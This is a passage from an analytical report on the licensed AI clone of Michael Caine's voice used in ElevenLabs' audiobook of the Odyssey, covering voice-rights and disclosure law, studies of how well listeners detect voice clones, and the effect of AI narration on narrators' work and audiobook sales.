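Cases are harder when the company denies having copied anyone. The radio presenter David Greene sued Google in January 2026 over a male voice in NotebookLM, a program that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Greene believes the voice imitates his, but Google says it belongs to an actor it hired. Many people sound alike, so a judge can't tell where a voice came from just by comparing two recordings. *The Odyssey* avoids this problem because ElevenLabs advertised whose voice it was using.

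### The bill in Congress

The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, would reduce the differences between state laws by creating a national right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on 18 June 2026, five days before the audiobook came out, the legal journalist Eileen McDermott (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*.

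The bill has not advanced since then. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Cruz alone blocked it on 30 September, when Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to move it forward. As of early December, it still appears to be pending. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and unless both houses pass the bill by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

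The bill would probably have changed little about Caine's deal. The version introduced in 2025 required a signed licence with a reasonably specific description of the uses, and limited a living adult's licence to ten years. The bill would do more for people whose voices are cloned without permission. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) explains that online platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas. Copyright owners can already demand the removal of infringing copies, but a cloned voice reading a public-domain poem may infringe no copyright, in which case that procedure does not help the person whose voice was cloned.

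Critics dislike removal on demand. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms. The worry is fair. A platform that risks liability for leaving something up, and very little for taking it down, will also remove a good deal of parody and criticism. But without some quick procedure, actors of modest means have to find and sue each uploader, which most won't do.

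### British law

Caine lives in Britain, where he has no general right to control how others use his voice. Performers there can control recordings of their performances to some extent, but those rights do not cover an imitation that copies no recording. His best claim against an unlicensed clone would be passing off, which protects a person's commercial reputation against misrepresentation. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002, after a radio station doctored a photograph to show him holding a radio with its name on it. Rihanna won another against Topshop in 2015 over a T-shirt with her picture, although the Court of Appeal stressed that English law gives celebrities no general right in their image.

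Both cases depended on the public being misled about the star's endorsement. The same recording could therefore be unlawful with the credit "Narrated by Sir Michael Caine" and lawful with "Narrated by an AI imitation of Michael Caine, made without his permission". This is a strange result for an actor who earns his living with his voice, since an honestly labelled imitation can take just as much work from him as a falsely labelled one. In Tennessee, the honest label would not make the recording lawful.

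Data protection law might provide some of the missing protection. Recordings of an identifiable living person are personal data, so a company needs a lawful basis for building a clone from them. But this protection ends at death and is an indirect way to get paid for a voice. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether performers needed better protection against digital replicas, possibly including a new personality right, but Parliament has not created one.

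Germany already has such a right. In August 2025, a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for using an AI imitation of the voice of Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German. The court relied on Lehmann's general right of personality, which English law lacks.

### What listeners must be told

The catalogue page for *The Odyssey* credits Caine but, unlike the landing page, does not mention AI until near the end of the description. Few listeners would take the ™ after his name to mean that the voice is synthetic. In the United States, anyone who claims a name as a trademark may add the symbol, even without registering it.

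Other retailers have rules that would have prevented this. When Spotify began accepting audiobooks made with ElevenLabs' software in February 2025, it said it would label them and begin their descriptions by stating that a digital voice narrates the book. Apple describes its own AI audiobooks as "narrated by a digital voice". ACX, through which independent producers sell on Audible, has long required human narration unless it authorises an exception. But ElevenLabs released *The Odyssey* only in its own app, so no other company checked the credit.

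No US federal rule requires an audiobook to disclose a synthetic narrator, though the general ban on deceptive business practices could apply to a misleading credit. New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026, but the law exempts audio advertisements and does not cover replicas of recognisable people. California's AI Transparency Act, with a start date of 2 August 2026, requires large AI providers to put hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems generate. These markers help software identify a clone, but people browsing a catalogue won't notice them.

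The most relevant rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide speech models to mark the models' output in a form that software can detect, though EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay this duty until 2 December for systems already on the market. It also requires anyone who uses a system to make a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial. ElevenLabs both provides the models and made the audiobook, so both duties could apply to it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

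The legal definition of a "deep fake" covers AI-generated audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic, regardless of consent or bad intentions. A licensed clone of Caine's voice resembles him by design. Whether it would falsely appear authentic depends on how good it is and perhaps on what listeners know. It would be awkward for ElevenLabs to argue that the clone sounds fake, because the audiobook is a showcase for the company.

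The disclosure rules are lighter for content that is part of an evidently artistic, creative or fictional work. The maker only has to disclose that it contains artificial material, in a way that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment. An epic poem with a cast and an orchestral score clearly qualifies, so ElevenLabs would not have to interrupt the story with a warning. It would still have to tell people clearly, no later than when they first encounter the recording, and the landing page does that.

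The catalogue page probably does not meet the legal requirement, since a listener can press play without reading the whole description. One spoken sentence before the poem begins would probably be enough.

ElevenLabs could argue that it had no duty to disclose, because Article 50 places that duty on those who use a system to generate such content, and the company made and released the recording in June, before the article applied. A regulator might answer that ElevenLabs still offers the audiobook to new listeners every day, and correcting the credit would cost the company less than disputing the point.

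### The same recording without a licence

If a small company had made the same thirteen-hour audiobook with a clone of Caine's voice and credited him by name without asking him, it would have little defence in Tennessee, since the voice is a recognisable simulation and the company knew it had no permission. In California, Caine could rely on *Midler* and on the use of his name, and could add a federal claim that the credit falsely implied his endorsement. In New York, he could cite the *Lehrman* ruling. The company would probably argue that an audiobook of Homer is protected expression. That argument would be weaker if the company had given the recording away to promote an app, as ElevenLabs did, because it would also be using the voice to advertise.

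Removing Caine's name would help the company less than it might expect. The Ford commercial did not name Midler either, and Caine's voice is at least as easy to recognise as Midler's. In Britain, though, removing the name and labelling the voice honestly might defeat a claim for passing off. Caine would then have to rely on data protection law or on rights in any recordings the company had copied.

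The EU's disclosure duty would be the same whether or not Caine had licensed his voice, because Article 50 protects the audience. A licensed clone could still breach it if the credit were misleading, and a clear label could satisfy it even if the clone infringed Caine's rights under other laws.

Winning in court would also require identifying a defendant. ElevenLabs has a form for reporting unauthorised use of a voice, according to its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), and can suspend the account responsible. It has no account to suspend when someone clones a voice with free software on a home computer and uploads the result anonymously. The Decoder noted that open-source cloning tools make it hard for rights holders to control their voices, and this applies equally to stars on the marketplace.

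The right of publicity belongs to the person whose voice is used, so Caine could sue if he had never consented. A narrator who lost work to his clone would have no claim under any of these laws, whether or not Caine had consented.

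## What listeners can hear and what they want

Whether Caine's clone is a "deep fake" under EU law depends partly on whether people would mistake it for a real recording. Researchers have tested how often listeners make that mistake with other voices. They know much less about whether people enjoy a long book read by a clone, or whether finding out about the AI spoils it. Whether listeners are fooled doesn't determine whether they enjoy the book, since someone could recognise the clone as AI within a minute and still listen happily to the end.

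### Clone or recording?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned 220 people's voices with ElevenLabs' instant method. Three hundred listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They were right about 67.4% of the real recordings and 60.8% of the clones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another 304 listeners, who weren't told that AI was involved, heard clips in pairs and judged whether both came from the same person. The median listener answered yes 83% of the time for a recording and a clone of the same speaker, compared with 100% for two recordings of one speaker and 11% for recordings of two people who sounded alike.

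Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used the same ElevenLabs method and found even less to separate the two. Fifty British listeners heard 40 recordings and 40 clones, each reading a single sentence, and called the recordings human 62% of the time and the clones 58%. Psychologists measure this kind of discrimination with a quantity called d′:

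d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real voices that listeners call human, F is the share of AI voices they call human, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A score of zero means listeners cannot tell real voices from AI voices. Here the score is 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 50 listeners.

Lavan and colleagues also tested voices invented by ElevenLabs' Voice Design tool, which were much easier to identify as artificial. Another 50 listeners judged them human 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the recordings. A copy of a real person's voice seems to be more convincing than an invented one. The supporting voices in *The Odyssey* reportedly come from real performers, so they are probably the more convincing kind.

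Both experiments used software from 2024 or earlier. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a newer and much larger experiment, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about real speech and the output of 138 systems. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a smaller 2021 version of the game, but only 61.3% of those from commercial systems, a group that includes ElevenLabs. The game deliberately showed hard fakes more often than easy ones, so the overall figure probably understates how well people would do with a system picked at random.

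Players also became worse at recognising real speech, correctly identifying 72.7% of the genuine recordings in 2021 and only 64.1% in 2026. Lavan and colleagues saw something similar within a single week of testing. Listeners judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81% of the time when the other voices were invented, but 62% of the time when they were clones. Good clones may therefore make listeners trust human narrators less, since someone who has been fooled once might start to doubt that a recording of Ian McKellen is real.

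How well listeners detect AI voices varies a good deal with the material. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that listeners did significantly better than chance. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used clips of scam calls, people averaged six right out of 16, which is worse than chance. The researchers blame this on listeners being misled by emotional cues that software can now imitate. A catch in the narrator's voice is therefore poor evidence that a person is reading.

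Practice at spotting AI voices helps a little at best. Players of Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after every clip, scored 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than 15, although the people who kept playing may have been better to begin with. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not improve their answers. Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5% of the time, though they warn that such programs do worse on unfamiliar systems. A clear credit line would help most listeners far more than training.

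### A voice people already know

The clones in these experiments mostly copied the voices of strangers, whereas millions of people know how Caine talks. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people then rated samples of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same samples.

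Listeners who didn't know the voices tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones lower, or at best about the same. Rosi and colleagues suggest that speech models smooth out accents and habits of speech, bringing voices closer to a norm that listeners like. Only people who already know a voice would notice that these features are missing.

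Any smoothing of the voice is awkward for a celebrity clone. Caine's voice is famous because it is so unusual, and people who would listen because of his name are the most likely to notice the change. A teenager who has never seen one of his films may find the clone very pleasant, but has little reason to prefer it to an anonymous voice. Comparing fans with friends is imperfect, since friends know each other's ordinary conversation and fans know a star's performances, many of them decades old.

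Rosi and colleagues' listeners rated a clone higher on every scale the closer it seemed to its original, so improving the likeness is worthwhile. Caine may have helped with that himself. His direct role was mainly as a consultant to help tune the replica, according to a summary of a Guardian report in AInauten's *You’re only supposed to blow the bloody hooves off*. The University of York study that uses his clone should eventually show more directly how well it passes for him.

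### From five seconds to thirteen hours

The clips in Barrington and colleagues' experiment lasted 5.4 seconds on average. The audiobook of *The Odyssey* is about 8,900 times as long. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) notes that almost all listening tests use short sentences, played one at a time.

More speech gives a listener more evidence. If every sentence carried a separate clue of the same strength, someone who heard n sentences and weighed them perfectly would reach

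d′ after n sentences = √n × d′ for one sentence

Starting from Lavan and colleagues' d′ of 0.1, a hundred sentences would raise d′ to 1, and a listener with no bias towards either answer would be right about 69% of the time instead of 52%. After 400 sentences, it would be 84%. Real listeners would do much worse than this, because they forget and because a clone's mistakes in one sentence tend to recur in the next. But they would probably still improve as they heard more. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately, although the link was fairly weak in a follow-up with 30 new listeners.

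Other features of an audiobook also make a clone harder to detect. In that follow-up, median accuracy was 77% for recordings of people answering questions in their own words and 57% for recordings of people reading from a script, as audiobook narrators do. In the main experiment, listeners were unanimously right about only six clips. All six were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and several "ums", which an audiobook engineer would remove. Lavan and colleagues cut the breaths out of both their human and AI recordings, which makes their test less like a phone call but somewhat more like a polished audiobook.

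Listeners in an experiment concentrate on the voice, and Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool in ordinary life. Audiobook listeners are often doing something else (86% named multitasking as a benefit in the Audio Publishers Association's 2026 survey), so they may miss signs of an AI voice that a paid participant would catch.

Some flaws bother listeners only when they are repeated. *Finding the Human Voice in AI* (Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues, 2025) notes that voice clones are often poor at reproducing the way pitch moves in natural speech. A listener might attribute one slightly flat sentence ending to the speaker's mood, but the same ending on every sentence could be maddening by the third hour. Listeners also can't tell from short clips whether Telemachus seems to have grown up between Book 1 and Book 21.

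### Enjoying a story read by a clone

Listeners in Liu and colleagues' study liked the chapters the system produced but did not rate a human reading of the same text. Most other evidence on enjoyment is less direct.

Patti Adank and Han Wang expected people to struggle with voice clones, but found that clones were easier to understand than human voices in noisy surroundings, according to AIP Publishing. That would be an advantage on a train, but it is less help with Bryant's Victorian syntax, where a listener may hear every word clearly and still lose track of who is doing what.

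Listeners' first impressions of voice clones are also fairly favorable. Lavan and colleagues' listeners rated clones slightly more dominant than the recordings (49.4 against 44.0 on a scale of 100) and about equally trustworthy. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* mentions evaluations in which synthetic speech scored higher for naturalness than real speech. But finding a sentence natural doesn't mean wanting to hear a whole book in that voice. A listener could rate every line of a narration highly and still abandon the book after a few chapters.

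The material being read probably matters as well. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, suggests that its subject may have slightly favoured the calm synthetic voices it used. A soothing voice could suit the quieter parts of the *Odyssey*, such as the scenes in Calypso's cave, but sound wrong when the Cyclops eats men alive or the suitors are slaughtered.

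### Once people know

The best way to find out whether people mind AI narration is to play everyone the same audio and change only what they are told about it. If the people told that the narrator is human enjoy it more, the label must be the reason.

*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a related experiment with written stories. People read stories about a civic issue and then learned that AI had written them. Reactions varied widely, and several people were upset. In the same project's user studies, members of the community concerned were mostly accepting, and they often said this was because they knew how the stories were made and that humans had overseen the process. The researchers note that this group may also have been polite because they were talking to a researcher, while the first group typed anonymous comments.

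If the context did make the difference, ElevenLabs should say more about its four producers, whose work is easy to miss in a description that credits "AI audio models". But a summary of local opinion is very different from an epic poem, and people may feel differently about a voice than about text.

### The 2026 survey

Each year the Audio Publishers Association asks American listeners about AI narration. Edison Research ran the latest survey online in February 2026, four months before *The Odyssey* came out. *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion* (Price, 2026) reproduces the main results. Of 1,020 people who had ever listened to an audiobook, 16% had heard one with an AI voice. The share willing to try one was 61%, down from 70% in 2025.

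A fall of nine points is too big to be an accident of who happened to answer. The association's announcement does not give the size of the 2025 sample, but if it was also 1,020, the standard error of the difference between the two years is

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 1,020 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 1,020) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. The fall is 4.3 times that, and statisticians usually take anything above about two seriously. The 2025 survey would have needed fewer than about 115 respondents for chance to be a reasonable explanation. This arithmetic assumes simple random samples, and online panels are messier. Even if that doubled the standard error, the fall would still just clear the usual threshold.

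So willingness very probably did fall among the kind of people who answer these surveys, but the reason isn't clear from the figures. Some people may have tried an AI narrator and disliked it, but only about 160 of the 1,020 reported having heard one, so bad experiences are unlikely to account for most of the change. A general souring on AI could have reduced willingness even among people who had never heard an AI narrator. A change in the wording of the question could also have affected the answers, and the announcement doesn't give the wording for either year.

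The 16% figure counts only people who knew what they were hearing. The true share may be higher, given how often listeners mistake clones for recordings and how some catalogues credit them. The 61% figure includes casual listeners, as 37% of those surveyed had not played an audiobook in the past year, and being "willing to try" is a weak commitment. If the association's overall mean of 3.8 audiobooks covers everyone surveyed, those who did listen in the past year averaged at most about six each, so thirteen hours of Homer would be a sizeable part of their year's listening.

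None of this was about famous voices. A person who refuses an anonymous AI narrator might make an exception for Caine, or might object more strongly to an AI clone of a voice they love. The 2027 survey could help if it asked about anonymous AI narrators and cloned famous voices separately.

### How people received *The Odyssey*

Most of the public response was to the announcement. Variety quoted two unimpressed readers. One asked sarcastically whether every other well-spoken human had been unavailable. The other pointed out that Caine had not lost his voice and "could have done this in his PJs". That is optimistic about recording an audiobook at 93, but the reader would apparently have welcomed the real Caine. Neither reader, as quoted, mentions how the recording sounds.

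Experts were more divided. The Audio Publishers Association's *June 2026 News Roundup* (2026) described the scholars and translators in Alter's article as having "mixed feelings". That is a fair description of Mendelsohn and Wilson, though neither was reviewing the thirteen-hour audiobook.

Plugged In, the entertainment site of the Christian organisation Focus on the Family, published a friendlier column. In *The Odyssey … With an AI Twist*, Unthank (2026) recommended the audiobook to anyone who wanted Homer's heroes with "a more classic cadence". Unthank quoted the poem's opening as "Sing to me of the man, Muse, the man of twists and turns", which comes from Robert Fagles's translation. Caine's clone reads Bryant's translation, which begins quite differently, so the recommendation does not seem to be based on hearing the recording's opening.

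Reviews by people who finished the recording are hard to find, and the ratings on ElevenLabs' own pages can't replace them. The ElevenReader landing page shows an average of 5.0 from 15 ratings, so all 15 people must have given five stars. But people who rate a free audiobook on its maker's site have rarely given up on it after ten minutes. Even if the 15 were a random sample of listeners, their ratings would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 18% of the whole audience being dissatisfied.

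The 39,400 listens on the catalogue page come from a larger group but don't show how much of the poem each person heard. The most important figure would be how many people who started Book 1 reached Book 24, which presumably only ElevenLabs could work out.

### The human recordings

Listeners can compare the clone with many human narrators. The running times below come from Variety's list of alternatives and from ElevenReader.

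| Voices | Text | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Caine's clone and 20 other AI voices | Bryant's translation | 13 h 19 min |
| Ian McKellen | Fagles's translation | 13 h 3 min |
| Claire Danes | Wilson's translation | 13 h 32 min |
| Dan Stevens | Fitzgerald's translation | 10 h 15 min |
| Stephen Fry | Fry's own retelling | 10 h 37 min |
| Benedict Cumberbatch and a BBC cast | Armitage's radio dramatisation | 3 h 49 min |

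McKellen's recording is 16 minutes shorter than the clone's and Danes's is 13 minutes longer, but these differences are weak evidence of pace because the translations have different numbers of words. Wording also suits some voices better than others. Fagles's translation, which McKellen reads, opens with short phrases that return to earlier words, and these might have suited Caine's clipped delivery much better than Bryant's long first sentence does. A listener who prefers McKellen's recording could therefore be responding to the translation rather than the voice.

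The 2004 BBC production is the only other one on the list with a full cast. Variety quotes a review in The Independent on Sunday that called it "as irresistible as gravity". The production shows that the *Odyssey* can work very well with many voices, but Simon Armitage wrote it for radio and cut the story to under four hours. ElevenLabs added a cast and a score to a complete Victorian poem written for one voice, which is harder to do well, whoever performs it.

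The listeners Variety quotes in praise of McKellen had heard the recording, while the readers who complained about Caine's clone were responding to a news story. Comparing their remarks therefore cannot support any conclusion about quality.

### A test of the narrator

A proper comparison would keep Bryant's text, the music, the effects and the 20 supporting voices, and replace only the narrator. ElevenLabs could hire a good actor to read the narrator's lines, then use voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording but largely keeps the performance. This would produce a second narration that also sounds like Caine, but with pauses chosen by a human actor.

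The differing credits on the company's landing page and catalogue page already supply the two labels the test needs. Volunteers who wanted to hear the poem could go at random into one of five groups:

| Narration | Credit |
|---|---|
| Clone reading from text | Caine's AI voice |
| Clone reading from text | Michael Caine |
| Actor, converted into Caine's voice | Caine's AI voice |
| Actor, converted into Caine's voice | Michael Caine |
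| Actor, in his own voice | The actor |

The difference between the two groups who heard the clone would measure the effect of the label. Comparing the clone with the actor whose voice was converted to Caine's, under the same credit, would show what a human performance adds, provided the conversion didn't make the recording worse. The last group would show whether Caine's voice and name add anything when the performance is already good. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell the truth to the people who saw the misleading credit.

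The best measure is probably how many people finish within, say, two months, with no payment for doing so. Questions about the plot would help too, such as why Odysseus loses his temper over the bed. Suppose 30% finish one version and 40% finish another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353 people

or roughly 1,765 in all, which is under 5% of the listens the audiobook had by November. The experiment still could not show whether Caine would have read the poem better than his clone does. For that, he would have to record at least a few pages himself, in his pyjamas if he likes.

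## Whether AI narration takes work from narrators

Publishers choose a narrator before listeners hear the book, so human narrators could lose work even if most listeners prefer them. ElevenLabs, Audible and Spotify say that AI mostly adds audiobooks nobody would otherwise have made. Ballerini and other narrators fear that it replaces people whom publishers would have hired. Both claims can be true, since they may apply to different books.

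### Which books are at risk

Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining AI narration* that Audible's ACX marketplace has put typical rates at about $200 per finished hour for narration and another $200 for editing and mastering. A finished hour holds about 9,300 words, so a 93,000-word novel runs for ten hours and costs about $4,000 to produce, half of which goes to the narrator. With ElevenLabs' self-directed tools, the author might spend $150 and their own time on the same novel.

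Suppose a publisher expects to earn R_h from a human recording and R_a from an AI one, and that they cost c_h and c_a to make. If the human recording would at least cover its cost, a publisher interested only in profit will hire the narrator when

R_h − R_a > c_h − c_a

For this novel the right-hand side is $3,850, so the narrator has to bring in at least that much more than the software would.

If the novel would earn only $2,000 with a human narrator, nobody will hire one, so an AI edition takes no work from narrators. Their work on a bestseller that would earn $500,000 is also safe, because switching to AI would raise profit only if it reduced income by less than 0.8%, and only 61% of listeners would try an AI narrator. Narrators could lose work on books between these extremes. A novel that would earn $6,000 makes a $2,000 profit with a human narrator, but an AI edition would be more profitable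 if it earned over $2,150, even though that is almost two-thirds less income.

The incomes in these examples are invented, and some publishers care about more than profit. Still, AI is most likely to replace human narrators on modest books that barely break even, and many narrators probably start out on those books.

### AI's share of American sales

American audiobook revenue reached $2.43 billion in 2025, up 9%, and publishers had more than 750,000 active titles, up 43%, according to the Audio Publishers Association's release, which Price reproduces. AI narration brought in 0.03% of the revenue:

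$2,430,000,000 × 0.0003 ≈ $730,000

That would pay for about 180 conventional recordings of a ten-hour novel.

In *News Summary*, written for the Alliance of Independent Authors, Holloway finds the 0.03% hard to believe because AI tools seem to explain much of the growth in titles. But many titles can together earn very little. In Scroll.in, Millicent Weber, an English lecturer at the Australian National University, cites a 2025 survey that put AI's share of new audiobooks at 23%. If that share also applied to the roughly 225,000 titles that American publishers added in 2025, about 52,000 would be AI-narrated. Even if those titles had earned all of AI's revenue, they would have averaged $14 each. This estimate is very rough because it combines two different surveys, but the average AI title would have to earn nearly 300 times as much to pay for a conventional recording.

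AI narration also appears to make up a very small share of listening on Audible. Friedman's *US Audiobook Sales Increased 9 Percent Last Year* reports that the company announced more than 50 million minutes of AI listening, or about 833,000 hours. Friedman does not say what period this covers. Audible's *Our Company* gives total listening for 2025 as nearly 6 billion hours. If all the AI listening took place that year, it was about 0.014% of the total. The 0.03% figure is therefore unlikely to be a mistake for 3%.

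The sales survey covers only association members who supply data, according to Publishers Weekly's *Audiobook Sales Rose 13% in 2024 to $2.2 Billion* (2025). The survey published a year earlier used data from 27 publishers, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.S. Audiobook Sales Hit $2 Billion in 2024* (2024). Audible is one of them, but it is unclear whether its figures include the self-published books it sells. Self-published authors have the strongest reason to use AI because they pay for recordings themselves.

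Free listening adds nothing to revenue either, so *The Odyssey* would not add to next year's figure however many people played it. Piracy brings in no revenue either, but it can reduce sales. Weber notes that one illegal AI reading of John Grisham's *The Widow* had over 80,000 views on YouTube, about twice the listens that ElevenReader showed for Caine's clone. Listeners called the voice in the Grisham reading "boring" and "awful", but some of them might otherwise have paid for the authorised recording. Those lost sales would reduce the income of a narrator with a share of the royalties and, eventually, the publisher's budget for new recordings.

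Revenue is also a poor measure of lost wages. A narrator who would have earned $2,000 from a ten-hour book loses that amount however many copies the AI edition sells. If AI had replaced narrators on 1,000 such books, they would have lost $2 million, nearly three times AI's recorded revenue. AI books have hardly any of the market, at 0.03%, but some narrators may still have lost a good deal of work.

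Holloway also argues that revenue per title must be falling, since the number of titles is growing faster than sales. The growth rates imply a drop of about 24%, to an average of roughly $3,240. This need not be bad for narrators. If all the extra titles were AI recordings that hardly anyone bought, average revenue per human recording would have risen by about 9%.

### How the shops let AI in

The main retailers' rules, as Rijo and The New Publishing Standard describe them, differ mostly in whether they accept AI recordings made with other companies' software.

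| Shop | AI narration it accepts |
|---|---|
| Audible | Amazon's own tools: Virtual Voice for self-published e-books, clones of some ACX narrators, and a service for selected publishers |
| Spotify | Recordings from outside software, with disclosure, and a free tool of its own |
| Apple Books | Recordings from outside software, with disclosure, and Apple's own digital voices |
| Google Play Books | AI-narrated audiobooks, including those made with Google's own tool |
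| Kobo | AI narration without restriction |

Audible matters most because it has about 63% of the American market, according to The New Publishing Standard, a trade blog that strongly favours AI. By May 2024, self-published authors had produced more than 40,000 titles through Amazon's Virtual Voice programme (Cader, 2024, *KDP Virtual Voice Beta Has Produced Over 40,000 Audible Titles*). *Audible is expanding its AI-narrated audiobook library* reported that a search of the site a year later returned over 50,000. Spread over 50,000 titles, Audible's 833,000 hours of AI listening come to about 17 hours each, less than two complete plays of a ten-hour book, and few authors would have paid a narrator $2,000 for so little listening.

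Audible's rules give narrators some protection. A publisher that makes an AI recording with ElevenLabs' software can't simply sell it there, so the publisher must hire a person, use Amazon's tools or give up sales at the biggest shop. But Audible can change its rules at any time, and it now sells AI narration to publishers, with over 100 voices in four languages at launch.

Spotify and Apple do not appear to publish comparable counts. Spotify's tool, which uses ElevenLabs' voices and lets each author make five audiobooks for free, is growing quickly. Albanese (2026) reported in *Spotify Expands Audiobook Creation Tools for Indie Authors to 21 New Markets* that Spotify extended the tool from the United States to 21 more countries in November 2026. Author registrations had more than doubled since the American launch, and over 60% of uploaded manuscripts had become published audiobooks.

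Chester Lau of Spotify told Albanese that the tools are for "books that would never have made it into audio", but the conditions of use don't restrict them to such books. Spotify asks for a self-published work and a validated payment profile, so an author who has saved $4,000 to hire a narrator also qualifies.

Google has pitched its own tool to publishers as a way to test demand before they pay for a human recording. This use could create work for narrators, since a publisher might hire one for a book that sold surprisingly well in a synthetic voice. How often this has happened is unknown.

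### What ElevenLabs offers publishers

ElevenLabs converts authors' e-books into audiobooks for free and pays the authors 60% of direct sales on ElevenReader, plus $0.20 for each hour streamed, according to Publishers Weekly. Authors can sell the same audiobook elsewhere. When the company introduced paid sales, it compared its 60% with rivals' rates of 40% for exclusive titles and 20% for others, Publishers Weekly reported. The magazine also reported that the app then had several thousand titles from independent authors and small publishers.

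The streaming rate shows why AI narration is appealing. At $0.20 an hour, a $4,000 human recording of a ten-hour book would need 20,000 hours of listening to recover its cost, equivalent to 2,000 people finishing the book. A $150 recording made with ElevenLabs' tools would need 75 such listeners. Many self-published authors could hope for 75 listeners but could not safely count on 2,000.

When ElevenLabs announced its HarperCollins deal, it said its software could produce an audiobook in as little as an hour, but it did not say how many titles the deal covered. The claim that these older foreign-language series would otherwise have gone unrecorded is at least plausible, since Audible's *2025* (2025) counts only about 50,000 audiobooks in Spanish, for 486 million native speakers.

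The shortage is much worse in parts of Africa. AkooBooks, a Ghanaian company, is building a catalogue largely with ElevenLabs' voices because human recording at scale isn't viable there, according to The New Publishing Standard. Its founder, Ama Dadson, admits that AI is still bad at emotion and at non-English languages and accents. It is hard to say that AkooBooks is taking jobs from narrators when so few of those jobs exist. But a country whose audiobook market begins with synthetic voices may never develop a profession of narrators, and that loss wouldn't appear in employment figures.

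Audiobooks added through AI narration can also compete with existing ones. Nearly 80% of listening on Audible is to older books (Audible, 2025), so a 1990s series newly narrated by AI could draw listeners away from human recordings. AI-narrated books account for 0.014% of listening, so this effect must be tiny so far.

In November 2026, the German publisher Argon began using AI narration to promote its full-length human readings, according to *argon startet KI-Experiment longstoryshort um Klassiker der Backlist zu bewerben* (2026). It is releasing half-hour AI versions of literary classics, starting with Heinrich Mann's *Professor Unrat*. ElevenLabs' software uses only licensed voices to read texts that Argon's editors have checked. If the experiment increases sales of the old readings, a narrator who took a flat fee for one years ago would gain nothing directly, but Argon would have a better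 reason to commission new ones.

### What is known about narrators' work

In October 2025, Audible said its studios had hired more narrators in 2023 and 2024 than ever before, which is the most direct public statement about hiring. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in hiring. But the statement covers the number of narrators hired, not their hours or pay, and each narrator could have recorded fewer books. American audiobook sales also grew by 9% in 2023 and 13% in 2024, so hiring might have risen faster without AI. Both years came before Audible offered AI narration to publishers.

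A survey for the Frankfurt Book Fair is more recent, but it was of people who hire narrators. *Who is Narrating the Future?* (Cox, 2026) reports that the consultancy Dosdoce.com questioned 85 experts, half from audio studios and most of the rest from publishers. Of these, 85% used AI somewhere in production, but only 17% used it in more than six stages. They said they used it alongside people rather than to replace them.

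Their savings partly fit that description. Vendors promise to cut costs by 85% to 95%, while respondents reported savings of 20% to 50% in their second and third years. On a $4,000 recording, a 50% saving is $2,000, which a producer would save either by keeping the narrator and automating all the editing or by keeping the editor and dropping the narrator. The survey data don't show which happened, and automating the editing would still put an editor out of work.

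Half of the barriers to wider use of AI narration came from limits set by agents, authors and publishers. Contracts that forbid AI may therefore be protecting some of narrators' current work, and these contracts could change faster than listeners' tastes.

The strongest evidence against these reassurances comes from Jason Johnson, the narrator who lost business when Apple's AI catalogue appeared. But he is only one narrator, and the timing alone can't show how much of the loss Apple caused. Checking whether his case is typical would require at least data on narrators' hours or earnings from before and after 2023, which neither SAG-AFTRA nor PANA appears to have published.

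Even those figures would mix the effect of AI with everything else that happened to the market. Spotify's expansion offers a way to separate them. Self-published authors in the United States got the free tool months before authors in Britain did, so a researcher could compare how the number of human recordings changed in each country over those months:

effect of the tool = (change in the United States) − (change in Britain)

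Suppose, with invented numbers, that American authors' bookings fell by 20% and British authors' by 5%. The tool would then account for about 15 percentage points of the American decline. Anything that affected both countries equally, such as a weak year for book sales, would cancel out. The comparison would fail if something else changed in only one country. It also has to sort bookings by where the author lives, since a British author may well hire an American narrator. ACX probably has much of the necessary data.

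### What the Voice Library pays

Performers can also earn money from AI by supplying voices. From the start of its Voice Library programme to November 2025, ElevenLabs paid out an average of about $1,100 per voice. A narrator paid $200 per finished hour would earn that from five and a half hours of audio, or roughly half a novel.

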